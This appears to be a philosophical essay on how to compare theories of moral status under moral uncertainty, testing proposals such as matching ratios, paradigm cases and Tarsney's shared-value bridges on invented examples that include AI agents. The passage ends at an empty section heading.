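# Using human suffering as a common unit for comparing theories of moral status

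## Why does comparing theories of moral status need a common unit?

A being has moral status when what happens to it matters morally for its own sake. Nearly everyone grants moral status to an adult human and denies it to a stone. People disagree about many of the cases in between, and lately about AI systems too. Part of the disagreement is about whether moral status comes from the capacity to feel, the capacity to act on reasons, or having preferences.

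Someone who cannot decide between these answers still has to decide how to treat the beings in question. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty (uncertainty about what is right, as opposed to what will happen) often advise weighing how likely each theory is against how much is at stake if it is true. This requires a common unit for comparing the size of value differences on one theory with the size of those on another. One proposal is to base the unit on a case that is bad on all the theories, such as a human in agony, and to measure everything else against it, including AI systems.

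### Three views of who counts

On the sentientist view, only beings capable of conscious feeling, above all pleasure and suffering, have moral status. *Digital Minds*, a survey of open research questions by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, describes a version of this as the more standard view and associates it with the philosopher Peter Singer. The sentientist's central example of something bad is a human in agony. An AI agent, a program that pursues goals over many steps, has no moral status on this view if it feels nothing, however badly its projects go.

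On the agency-based view, having goals, planning or acting on reasons is enough for moral status. Mogensen and colleagues cite Shelly Kagan for the idea that certain kinds of agency might suffice even without consciousness. The unfeeling AI agent therefore counts, and so does the human in agony, since she is also an agent. But the view doesn't specify what is bad for those who count. One adherent may think agony is bad for anyone who feels it, while another may think it harms a person by impairing her ability to plan or carry anything through.

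On the preference-based view, a being's preferences determine its interests. The human in agony wants the pain to stop more than she wants almost anything else, and the strength of that unmet preference makes her situation so bad. Versions of the view differ on the AI agent. If a preference requires felt desire, the agent has no preferences. If a system only needs to steer reliably towards some outcomes and away from others, then cancelling the agent's project goes against its interests, even though it feels nothing.

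In humans and many animals, feeling, agency and preference occur together, so the three views rarely lead to different conclusions in practice. A digital mind is a computer system that has or might have experiences, preferences or agency that matter morally. It could have one of these without the others. Mogensen and colleagues, who use the term only for conscious systems, make a similar point about traits that occur together in animal minds.

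### Doubts about facts and doubts about morality

A person may be unsure whether an AI system feels anything, which is a question of fact, however hard to answer. Even if she knew every fact about the system, she might still be unsure whether feeling is what matters morally.

A convinced sentientist can handle doubt about whether AI agents feel anything within her own theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives each of 1,000 AI agents a 1 per cent chance of feeling something a tenth as bad as an hour of human agony. The group's expected suffering is then 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 hour of human agony, which she can compare directly with one person's hour. Her estimates may be poor, but they are all on a single scale of suffering. Once she begins to wonder whether unfelt preferences also count, she has to weigh a person's suffering on one theory against an AI agent's cancelled projects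 on another, and neither theory includes a rate for converting between the two.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue against treating moral doubt very differently from factual doubt. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, look like necessary truths, and it sounds odd to speak of the chance that a necessary truth holds. But the value of the thousandth decimal digit of π is also a necessary truth, and a person who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have reason to put a lot of effort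 into finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. That seems absurd, and the same reasoning applies to someone uneasy about deleting an AI agent. The example supports using one rule for both kinds of doubt where the stakes are comparable, but whether stakes are comparable across moral theories is a separate and harder question.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend for such cases copies the standard treatment of risk. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, expressed as a number on that theory's scale. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the sum, over theories, of one's credence in each theory (one's degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1) times the choiceworthiness of A on that theory:

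EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

The best option is the one with the highest total. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory that scores giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to her family at 10. She has credence 0.6 in a theory of special obligations that scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The charity's total is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The charity has the higher total, even though she thinks the theory favoring it is less likely, because the two options' scores differ much more on that theory.

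On the standard account, those scores come from how a theory ranks options, including risky ones. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C. If getting B for certain is exactly as good, on that theory, as a fair coin toss between A and C, then the step from C to B is the same size as the step from B to A. If the theory's ranking of gambles satisfies a few consistency conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this method gives an interval scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, though every number is different.

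A theory's ranking doesn't determine a zero point or the size of a unit. If the function CW represents a theory, so does a × CW + b, for any positive number a and any number b. This is a positive affine transformation, and a theory's scale is unique only up to such changes. The constant b doesn't affect which option has the higher total, because it adds the same amount to each, but the multiplier a can. If we divide both of the impartial theory's scores by 100, the charity gets 10 and the family 0.1. The theory is unchanged, with the same ranking and the same ratios. But the charity's total is now 4 + 24 = 28 and the family's is 0.04 + 36 = 36.04, so the lottery winner should give the money to the family.

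Some moral views may have no measure of how wrong an act is. Makins gives the Ten Commandments as an example, and an agency-based view made up of flat prohibitions would be another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives some reason to doubt that serious moral views merely rank acts. On a theory that only ranked them, giving $4,999 to a charity would be worse than giving $5,000, and bombing a school would be worse than both, but it couldn't be a *lot* worse. That is hard to believe of any serious moral view, so most probably have some notion, even if a vague one, of how much worse one act is than another.

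### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that value can't be compared across moral theories because each theory's unit can be rescaled freely. MacAskill and colleagues credit this argument to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, though they reject it. In their version, roughly, a theory's ranking of gambles determines the relative sizes of value differences within the theory but leaves the unit open. If a theory's choiceworthiness consists only of that ranking, it is meaningless to call one unit on this theory larger than, smaller than or equal to one unit on another. Most of the dispute is about whether choiceworthiness consists of anything more. Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) reaches the same conclusion differently. It gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value, then attributes the problem to the assumption that comparisons between theories are meaningful, which it considers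 false. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the counterexample depends on a dominance principle that nobody should accept if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires us to be.

An older objection, which has less to do with measurement, comes from Gracely (1996). In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, he argued that ethical frameworks understand ethics in such fundamentally different ways that comparing degrees of support between them is "intrinsically invalid". Makins rightly separates this objection from the worry about units, since a shared measuring procedure would answer only the latter. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither contains a rate for trading happiness against virtue, so averaging their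 scores would be like averaging inches with degrees Celsius. The sentientist and preference-based views are slightly easier to compare because human agony is bad on both, though it is less clear whether it is bad for the same reason.

James Hudson, another early sceptic, gave pleasure and self-realization as two values that obviously could not be compared. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Rebecca, who is evenly split between the theory that a good life is one of pleasure and the theory that it is one of self-realization. She can choose nearly all the pleasure and almost no self-realization, the reverse, or a middle path on which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Surely she should take the middle path, so they infer that people have some sense of how even these values compare.

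The inference is sound but limited. If the middle path gives up a thousandth of what each theory has to offer, it is the best option as long as neither theory's stakes are more than 999 times the other's. Rebecca therefore needs only a very rough idea of the unit, but many decisions about digital minds require a more precise one.

### An invented example

A hypothetical donor can spend a sum of money either to spare one person an hour of agony or to keep 1,000 AI agents from having their projects cancelled. She can also spend nothing. She knows for certain that the agents have preferences about their projects but feel nothing. She has credence 0.6 in a sentientist view and 0.4 in a preference-based view on which unfelt preferences count. On the preference-based view, each agent's loss is 0.01 times as bad as the person's hour of agony, so the 1,000 losses together are 10 times as bad. The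 numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose the hour of agony is worth 1 on the sentientist view and k on the preference-based view.

| Option | Sentientist view (0.6) | Preference-based view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the person | 1 | k | 0.6 + 0.4k |
| Protect the agents' projects | 0 | 10k | 4k |
| Spend nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of 10 to 1 is part of the preference-based view, and an adherent could defend it by arguing about preferences. The number k, which is the multiplier a from the affine transformation, is not part of either view. It expresses how much an hour of human agony matters if the preference-based view is true, relative to how much it matters if the sentientist view is true. The option that favors the agents has the higher expected value when 4k is greater than 0.6 + 0.4k, which means k must be greater than 1/6.

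Perhaps the most natural way to fix k is to treat an hour of human agony as equally bad whichever theory explains its badness, so that k = 1. Sparing the person then scores 1 and protecting the agents scores 4. With k = 1, protecting the agents scores higher for any credence in the preference-based view above 0.1.

Another way is to give each theory the same range, so that the distance between the best and worst available options is equal on both. The sentientist scores run from 0 to 1 and the preference-based scores from 0 to 10k, so k = 0.1. The person now scores 0.64 and the agents 0.4, so the donor gives the money to the person. She has changed only the unit, not her credences or either theory's account of what is good.

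### Three responses

Sceptics take this as a reason to stop comparing. Gracely advises acting on the most defensible theory, which for the donor is the sentientist view, so she would give to the person. MacAskill and colleagues show that this advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the donor notices that her sentientism comes in two versions, one that weighs everybody's suffering equally and one that gives extra weight to the worst off, and she splits her 0.6 evenly between them. Both versions still favour the person, but at 0.3 each they are now less likely than the preference-based view, at 0.4, so the money goes to the agents. Defenders of the rule have tried to repair it by merging theories that will never disagree in practice. But most theories disagree somewhere, so a realistic person ends up following a "favourite" theory that she hardly believes.

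MacAskill and colleagues also think that scepticism rules out too much. People readily say that killing animals is far more wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they do not, and they seem to mean something by it. If every unit were arbitrary, that claim would be meaningless. A sceptic can accept this conclusion, but it is very counterintuitive.

Structural accounts set the common unit using only the shape of each theory's value scale, such as its range or variance. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the ranges, which he compared to giving each voter one vote regardless of how strongly the voter feels. Andrew Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people and cannot be unfair to a theory. In the donor's case, equalising the ranges also means that no number of agents could change the decision. If there were a million agents instead of 1,000, the preference-based total would rise to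 10,000k, so k would have to fall to 0.0001. The agents' option would still score 0.4, and the person's option would still win.

Equalising ranges lowers the value of a human on the more inclusive theory. MacAskill and colleagues give a parallel case with animals, in which two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans but one also counts animals, at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals brings the inclusive theory's total to 500. Equalising the ranges reduces the value of the 100 humans to 20 on the inclusive theory. Anyone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues think this comparison is wrong, and it is hard to see why learning that animals matter would justify valuing humans less. They would still use a structural method,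 equalising variance, for theories that really cannot be compared. For the donor, it gives a k of about 0.105 and so the same verdict as equalising ranges.

Content-based accounts compare theories using what the theories value as well as the shape of their scales. Some rely on something that both theories value in the same way, and others assume a single scale of value on which every theory places its options. Setting k = 1 because human agony is equally bad on both views is a content-based choice. Its anchor, the case whose value stays fixed across theories, is a human in agony.

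A common unit also has drawbacks. At k = 1, a million agents outweigh the person on any credence in the preference-based view above one in 10,000. Makins calls this effect swamping and describes it as the downside of being sensitive to stakes at all. Software is cheap to copy, so real cases could involve large numbers of agents. Setting k = 1 also assumes that an hour of agony is as bad if preferences are what matter as it is if feelings are, and that assumption needs a defense. The donor could be quite wrong about it without changing her decision, since the agents stay ahead by 2 to 0.8 even at k = 0.5. The money would go to the person only if she believed that the person's agony matters less than a sixth as much on the preference-based view as on the feeling-based one.

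## Can a paradigm case or a matching ratio define the unit?

Setting k = 1 in the donor's case means treating an hour of human agony as equally bad on the sentientist view and the preference-based view. The obvious defence is a common-ground account, which finds something the two views already agree on and makes that the unit. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) notes that such an account has to explain what it is for two theories to share a part. It also has to identify a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both. One early proposal uses ratios that match across theories, and another uses familiar examples of acceptable and terrible acts.

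### Matching ratios

Ross (2006) argued in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* that when choosing which ethical theory to act on, we should consider each theory's disparity as well as its probability. A theory's disparity is the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. A theory on which no option is better than any other has a disparity of zero in every unit, so Ross could reject it as a guide to action however probable it was. Theories with disparities above zero are harder to compare because their disparities come in different units. Ross suggested looking for pairs of options where "the difference between their values is the same according to both ethical theories" and using that difference as the unit.

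But anyone who knows that a difference is the same on both theories already knows how the theories compare. MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross never explained what makes a difference the same. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, offered something closer to a test. Take three options, A, B and C, that both theories rank in the same order:

If (CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)) = (CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)),

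then CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

The first line is about a background ratio, a ratio of value differences on which the two theories agree. Changing a theory's unit doesn't change its ratios of differences, so we can check whether two theories match on them without knowing how their units compare. If they match, the two theories' scores for A, B and C differ at most by a multiplier and a constant. The second line sets the multiplier to 1.

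For example, suppose someone is evenly split between humans-only and animal-inclusive utilitarianism, and a dog's life is worth half a human's on the inclusive theory. Let A be rescuing two people, B rescuing one and C rescuing nobody. On the humans-only theory these score 2, 1 and 0. On the inclusive theory they score 2m, m and 0, where m is the unknown multiplier. On both theories, the step from C to B is as large as the step from B to A, so the background ratio is 1 on each and the method gives m = 1. A human life is then worth 1 on either theory, and a dog's life is worth 0.5 on the inclusive one. If she has to choose between one person and a group of dogs, saving the person has an expected value of 1 and saving each dog adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she should save the dogs only if there are more than four.

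MacAskill and colleagues also compare the two theories this way. They make the same point about two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only people alive now and one that also counts future people. Whatever affects only present people matters equally on both.

Sepielli called the options on which the theories match a "background ranking." The ranking can also help measure options outside it, if a person holds conditional beliefs that compare a disputed difference with differences in the ranking. For example, a person might be sure how a small lie, a broken promise and an assault compare, but unsure whether it is wrong to delete an AI agent that has preferences and no feelings. She might believe that *if* deleting the agent is wrong, then deleting it is worse than keeping it by as much as the broken promise is worse than the lie. She can then multiply the size of that difference by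 her credence that deleting the agent is wrong. The method needs further work for people who hold several of these conditionals, or whose background rankings match only in part, and Sepielli discusses both complications.

### One pair of theories, many exchange rates

The counterexample that refuted the method compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, a life's contribution to the total is the square root of the years lived, so each extra year adds less than the one before.

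Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each nine more years. The options are to save both, only Annie, or neither. Under both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, saving the second girl adds exactly as much value as saving the first, so the background ratio is 1 for both theories and the method applies. The value of saving one girl is 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. If these values represent the same difference, then 1 prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units.

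Now suppose Annie and Betty are 64 and the drug would still give each of them nine years. The background ratio is 1 again, for the same reason. The utilitarian value of saving one of them is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, about 0.544, so 1 prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. MacAskill and colleagues round 0.544 to 0.5 and get 18.

No special feature of these two ages causes the trouble. For a person aged a who gains n years, the exchange rate works out as n / (√(a + n) − √a), which simplifies to √(a + n) + √a. It rises with every year of age:

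| Age when saved | Years gained | Utilitarian value | Prioritarian value | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 9 | 9 | 0.544 | 16.5 |

At most one of these rates can be right, and the choice between them can change a decision. Suppose someone evenly split between the two theories has a drug that can give nine more years to a 16-year-old or twelve to a 64-year-old. In utilitarian units, treating the younger person is worth 9 on utilitarianism and r on prioritarianism, where r is the exchange rate. Treating the older person is worth 12 on utilitarianism and about 0.718 × r on prioritarianism. If r = 9, the totals are 18 for the younger person and about 18.5 for the older, so the older person gets the drug. If r = 16.5, the totals are 25.5 and about 23.8, so the younger person gets it.

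The method also conflicts with prioritarianism. The method implies that saving the 16-year-old is worth the same on both theories, and so is saving the 64-year-old. Since the two rescues are equally good on utilitarianism, they would have to be equally good on prioritarianism too. But the central claim of prioritarianism is that nine years do more good for someone who has had only 16 than for someone who has had 64, and on this version they do about 1.8 times as much.

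The matching ratio shows very little about whether the theories agree on how much a single person matters, although the method treats it as showing that they do. Both theories add up value person by person, and the two people in each example are exactly alike, so saving two must be worth twice as much as saving one. Any theory that adds this way would give the same ratio, however much a single person matters on that theory.

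MacAskill's thesis credits Toby Ord with noticing the inconsistency. Sepielli accepted the objection and withdrew the method in his 2010 dissertation. I think he had little choice, because the rates from the younger and older pairs came from the same rule applied in the same way, and the rule contained no reason to prefer either.

The problem also arises without prioritarianism. In the donor's case, the agents' losses count 10 times as much as the hour of agony on the preference-based view. If she applies the method to sparing two people, one person or nobody, then k = 1 and the agents score higher. But she could just as well apply it to packages. Let A be sparing two people and protecting two groups of 1,000 agents, B sparing one person and protecting one group, and C doing nothing. The sentientist scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the preference-based scores are 22k, 11k and 0. The background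 ratio is 1 on both views, so the method sets 11k equal to 1, which makes k = 1/11. The person now scores about 0.64 and the agents about 0.36, so the money goes to the person.

I think she picked the wrong options, since the packages contain something that only one of the theories values. But correcting her choice on these grounds means no longer using ratios to define the unit. She would instead look at what the theories value and build the unit from whatever they both value, which is roughly the repair that Tarsney proposes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*.

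A different repair would require the two theories to match on all options, so that nobody could pick a convenient three. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism would fail this test, so the method could not compare them. Few interesting pairs of theories would pass, and the method could still go wrong for those that did. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient. He later decides that the two are equally valuable. If he has concluded that rationality adds nothing, then humans matter a tenth as much as he had thought. If he has concluded that animals are rational in the relevant sense, then animals matter ten times as much as he had thought. The two resulting theories agree on every ratio, so the stricter method would have to treat them as equal, even though the second is an amplified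 version of the first, with ten times as much at stake throughout.

### Acts as prototypes

Sepielli briefly suggested another proposal in the same dissertation, a few pages after withdrawing the first. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. There might similarly be paradigms of morally acceptable and morally heinous acts, and these might define the size of a unit of choiceworthiness. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the difference in choiceworthiness between listening to music and killing for fun, each described in great detail, would be one unit on every theory.

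A single prototype avoids the earlier inconsistency because it sets only one exchange rate. If Sepielli had made saving a 16-year-old for nine years the prototype, a prioritarian unit would have equalled 9 utilitarian units, and the 64-year-old's case would not have affected the rate. But it is difficult to find a pair of acts that can serve as the prototype for every theory.

Ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves, shows how badly a pair of options can fail to define a common unit. Suppose, with figures I have made up, that a killer is sure to get away with it, and that killing for fun leaves him worse off than listening to music by only the value of two cups of tea. If this difference is one unit on egoism, a cup of tea is worth half a unit. On utilitarianism, one unit is the whole difference between listening to music and murder. For someone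 with credence 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism, each cup of tea she drinks would then count for 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 units on the egoist side, and preventing such a murder would count for 0.9 units on the utilitarian side, so drinking nineteen cups of tea would outweigh preventing the murder.

If the killer would enjoy killing more than the music, egoism ranks the two acts in the opposite order. No positive multiplier can then make the two differences equal, so the prototype gives no unit.

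MacAskill and colleagues think that the same will happen with any pair of acts, because moral theories disagree so much. The most promising candidates might be choices that affect only the person choosing, such as whether to drink a cup of tea now or keep writing. Utilitarians and egoists might well agree about the tea, but average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, disagrees with total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total welfare.

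If the tea adds one unit of welfare, it adds 1 to the total and 1/N to the average, where N is the number of people. The total and average views can give the tea the same value only once someone has chosen N. Matching them at 8 billion people means multiplying every score on the average view by 8 billion, and matching them at 80 billion makes those scores ten times larger. MacAskill and colleagues say it is hard to see how anyone could choose N non-arbitrarily.

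If someone used the present population, the average view would gain weight with every birth, even though she had learned nothing new about ethics. She could instead use the population on a particular date, but she would need a reason for choosing that date.

### Human agony as the prototype for three views

MacAskill and colleagues reject the paradigm case as a fundamental explanation of how comparisons between theories are possible. But the donor is unsure only between views of moral status, so a paradigm case that works for those views would be enough for her. A human in agony is the natural choice.

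The restriction excludes egoism for a principled reason. The sentientist, agency-based and preference-based views all hold that a human being matters for her own sake, whereas on egoism a stranger's agony gives me no reason to act unless it affects me. An egoist can think that the stranger suffers terribly, but he can't grant her moral status in the sense the three views are about. The three views also agree that it is worse for her to be in agony than not, so the difference has the same sign on all of them.

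Average utilitarianism is harder to exclude. A view about who counts doesn't settle how to combine their interests, and the donor may find averaging plausible. Suppose she averages on both her sentientist view and her preference-based view. On the first she divides total welfare by 8 billion humans (leaving animals aside), and on the second by 8 billion humans and 8 billion AI agents. She sets an hour of human agony equal on both. If the number of agents then grows to 72 billion, the sentientist divisor stays the same but the preference-based one rises from 16 billion to 80 billion, so an hour of agony now matters only a fifth as much on the preference-based view as on the sentientist one. Her anchor, like the cup of tea, held only at one population, and copying software can change that population. She can avoid this by giving averaging no credence, but that is a substantive ethical commitment,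 and agreeing that agony is bad doesn't require it.

Even if all her views add up harms, she has to say which agony she means. The proposal calls for options specified in great detail, but "a human in agony" covers many cases. Suppose ten hours of agony are ten times as bad as one hour on the sentientist view but only four times as bad on the preference-based view, perhaps because the wish for the pain to stop doesn't grow in proportion to how long it lasts. If she takes one hour as the prototype, k = 1. If she takes ten hours, she sets 4k equal to 10, and k = 2.5.

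At her original credences, the agents get the higher value with either prototype. But a donor with credence 0.95 in the sentientist view and 0.05 in the preference-based one would assign the person 1.0 and the agents 0.5 with the one-hour prototype, and about 1.08 and 1.25 with the ten-hour prototype. Her choice between two examples of human agony would therefore determine whom she helps, and nothing in the three views favours either one.

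The donor can infer that k is greater than zero because the views agree that agony is bad. To get k = 1, she needs agony to be *equally* bad on each view. Sepielli's suggestion would make that true by definition, just as defining the kilogram as the mass of the Paris cylinder meant that nobody could discover that the cylinder weighed more than a kilogram.

The badness of human agony doesn't seem to be fixed by definition. One person might think that agony is worse if preferences matter than if feelings do, because the wish for it to stop is so strong and wanting counts for more than feeling would. Another might think it is less bad, because on the preference view the pain itself doesn't count, only the unmet wish. They appear to be disagreeing about ethics, and each could give the other reasons. If an hour of agony were one unit by definition, both would be contradicting themselves. Similarly,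 in MacAskill and colleagues' example, Thomas seems able to wonder whether humans matter less than he used to think, and a prototype fixed on humans would make that question meaningless.

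## Can theories share a unit because they value the same thing?

Matching ratios failed because they ignored what the theories value. In 2018 Tarsney proposed basing the unit on something both theories value. If both value it for its own sake and for the same reasons, then a given amount of it should be worth the same on both, and that amount can serve as the unit.

### Clara and the value of beauty

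Tarsney gives the example of Clara, who is certain that the right act is the one with the best consequences, that pleasure is good in itself, and that pain is bad in itself. She is unsure whether other things, such as beauty, friendship or knowledge, are also good in themselves. In the simplest version, she divides her credence between T₁, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and T₂, on which beauty matters too.

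Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon according to T₂. If Clara's credence in T₁ is p, the expected value of an option O is

EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

This is ordinary expected value, simplified. The option is worth hedons(O) on T₁ and hedons(O) + aesthetons(O) on T₂. When Clara weights these by p and 1 − p and adds them, the pleasure terms sum to hedons(O), so pleasure counts in full, while beauty counts only in proportion to her credence that it has value.

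Suppose that p = 0.6, and that Clara can go to a party that offers 10 hedons or a concert that offers 7 hedons and 10 aesthetons. The party is worth 10 and the concert is worth 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11. She should go to the concert, even though she would enjoy the party more and thinks that pleasure is probably the only thing that matters.

Clara takes her only exchange rate from T₂. She doesn't need one from T₁, where beauty is worth nothing, or from outside both theories. The method also works if she believes in several pluralist theories with different rates for beauty, or even infinitely many. She sets the value of a hedon at 1 on each of them and calculates expected choiceworthiness in the usual way. If she splits her remaining 0.4 evenly between T₂ and a theory on which the same amount of beauty is worth four hedons, the concert's beauty is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 10, and the concert's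 total rises to 17.

### When a hedon isn't worth the same

Tarsney stipulates that T₁ and T₂ have identical accounts of why pleasure is valuable, and he gives a case in which the stipulation fails. Clara might also be unsure about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. She might think that if realism is true, only certain experiences have value, but that if it is false, morality can only be the pursuit of whatever people happen to value in a distinctively moral way, which includes beauty and knowledge as well as pleasure. So she would accept hedonism if realism is true and pluralism if it is false. Pleasure is good on both theories, but there is no obvious reason to think a hedon is worth the same amount on each.

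Suppose, using invented figures, that a hedon is worth 1 if realism is true and 0.2 if it is false. The party is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, and the concert is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 17 = 5.56, so Clara should go to the party. If her doubts about realism were independent of her doubts about beauty, a hedon would have the same average value on both theories, and the concert would win as before.

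A person who is unsure about moral status could easily be drawn to theories that disagree about whether objective values exist. She might find sentientism plausible because she finds it credible that pain is objectively awful. She might also suspect that there are no objective values, in which case beings' own wants are the only source of value, and an AI agent's wants are as good a source as anyone's. Her sentientism would then depend on realism and her preference-based view on anti-realism, so she would need some further reason to treat an hour of human agony as equally bad on both.

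### Bridges between theories with nothing in common

Tarsney extends the method to theories that don't share a value. Suppose Clara has some credence in a theory on which only pleasure matters, some in a theory on which only knowledge matters, and some in a theory on which both do. The third theory includes an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge, so it can act as a bridge between the other two. A unit of pleasure is worth the same on the pleasure theory as on the bridge, and a unit of knowledge is worth the same on the knowledge theory as on the bridge.

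MacAskill and colleagues use a similar case against structural accounts. Abel is unsure whether pleasure has value, or accomplishment, or both, but he has no doubt about how they compare if both do. His beliefs give these scores:

| Option | Only pleasure | Only accomplishment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lots of pleasure, little accomplishment | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B: lots of accomplishment, little pleasure | 0 | 200 | 200 |
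| C: moderate amounts of both | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Equalising the ranges would halve the scores in the accomplishment column. The accomplishment in B would then be worth as much on the accomplishment theory as the pleasure in A is on the pleasure theory, although Abel is sure that it is worth twice as much if both count. This can change what he should do. If his credences are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, he should choose B on his own scores, which total 65 for A, 80 for B and 72.5 for C. With equal ranges the totals are 60, 40 and 50, so he should choose A.

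In a passage that Tarsney quotes, the sceptic Hudson describes an agent who gives probability 0.6 to the view that only pleasure is good and 0.4 to the view that only self-realization is. One act produces ten units of pleasure and two of self-realization, and another produces nine and thirty. Hudson thought such cases were hopeless because the agent is certain that one of the two values is worthless, so she can't compare their units. But if she moves a little of her credence to a theory on which both count, that theory gives her an exchange rate between the units. The second act then has the higher expected value as long as a unit of self-realization is worth more than about a nineteenth of a unit of pleasure.

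A 1 per cent credence in the bridge theory fixes the rate just as firmly as a 50 per cent credence, which may seem to give a lot of weight to a theory the agent thinks is false. Tarsney replies that the bridge doesn't have to be true, because the question is what it is rational for her to do given her beliefs, including her credence in the bridge. Abel's case suggests that she may not even need that credence, only a firm view about how the values would compare *if* both counted.

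MacAskill and colleagues contrast Abel with Beth, who is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be absolutely incomparable if both had value. She can reasonably think that the pleasure theory and the accomplishment theory are incomparable too. A structural account would still give her an exchange rate between them, but Tarsney's method would not.

The donor might also need a bridge, because a strict sentientist view counts only how the agony feels and a strict preference-based view counts only the unmet wish for it to stop. A hybrid view that counts both, and treats the unmet wish as half as bad as the feeling, would connect the two. The badness of an hour of agony would then be 1 on the sentientist view, 0.5 on the preference-based view and 1.5 on the hybrid view. A bridge can therefore make the theories comparable and still give a k other than 1. The event of a human in agony contains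 several things that a theory might value, and only those things, not the event as a whole, can be shared content.

### Comparability classes

Tarsney uses "comparability class" for a cluster of theories whose shared features allow quantitative comparison. The bridges between theories depend on his assumption, which he doesn't argue for, that comparability is transitive. This means that if T₁ is comparable with T₂ and T₂ with T₃, then T₁ is comparable with T₃.

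The shared feature can be a confidence threshold instead of a value. Another of his agents, David, accepts absolute moral prohibitions and thinks that one applies whenever he is more than 50 per cent confident that its conditions are met. David has to decide whether to kill a man who is about to kill ten innocent people. He doesn't know whether the man is a malicious attacker or an innocent threat. He is also unsure whether to accept a theory that prohibits killing innocent threats or one that permits it. Since both theories have the same threshold, he can apply it to his combined uncertainty. If, for example, he is 70 per cent confident that the man is innocent and independently 60 per cent confident that killing innocent threats is wrong, the chance that the killing violates a prohibition is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This is below the threshold, so he may kill the man.

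Someone whose agency-based views all prohibit deleting beings with goals could use the same reasoning to decide whether she may delete an AI agent. But David's threshold gives no rate for weighing a violation against an hour of agony, so it helps only someone who is unsure which theory of prohibition is correct and gives no credence to other kinds of theory.

Theories can also share content and still be hard to compare. Suppose Simone is split between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, on which the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as those of people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, the sufficientarian theory might double the weight of the badly off or halve the weight of everyone else. Tarsney thinks the reasons behind the theory will often settle which. If deprivation is bad over and above the suffering it causes, the badly off count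 for more than they do on utilitarianism. If people who already have enough can no longer demand that others value their wellbeing equally, the well off count for less. If the double weight is a brute fact, the two theories are still what Tarsney calls roughly comparable, because the badly off count for somewhere between 1 and 2 times as much as they do on utilitarianism.

Knowing the range in which a weight lies can be enough to make a decision. Suppose Simone gives each theory a credence of 0.5 and can give either 10 units of wellbeing to the well off or some smaller number to the badly off. If the true weight lies anywhere between 1 and 2, she should help the well off when the smaller number is 6 and the badly off when it is 8. When it is 7, the answer depends on whether the weight is below or above 1.5. The donor could treat k the same way and act with some confidence whenever every plausible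 value leads to the same decision.

Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may turn out to be few and small. Where two classes can't be compared, he suggests weighing the theories within each class against each other, then making a best guess between the classes. His main aim is to rebut the sceptics' general argument. Some values, such as duties to family and to country, may be incomparable even within a single theory, but that doesn't mean investors should stop comparing expected returns. Likewise, even if utilitarianism can't be compared with Kant's ethics, Clara needn't stop weighing concerts against parties.

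### Adding beings to the list

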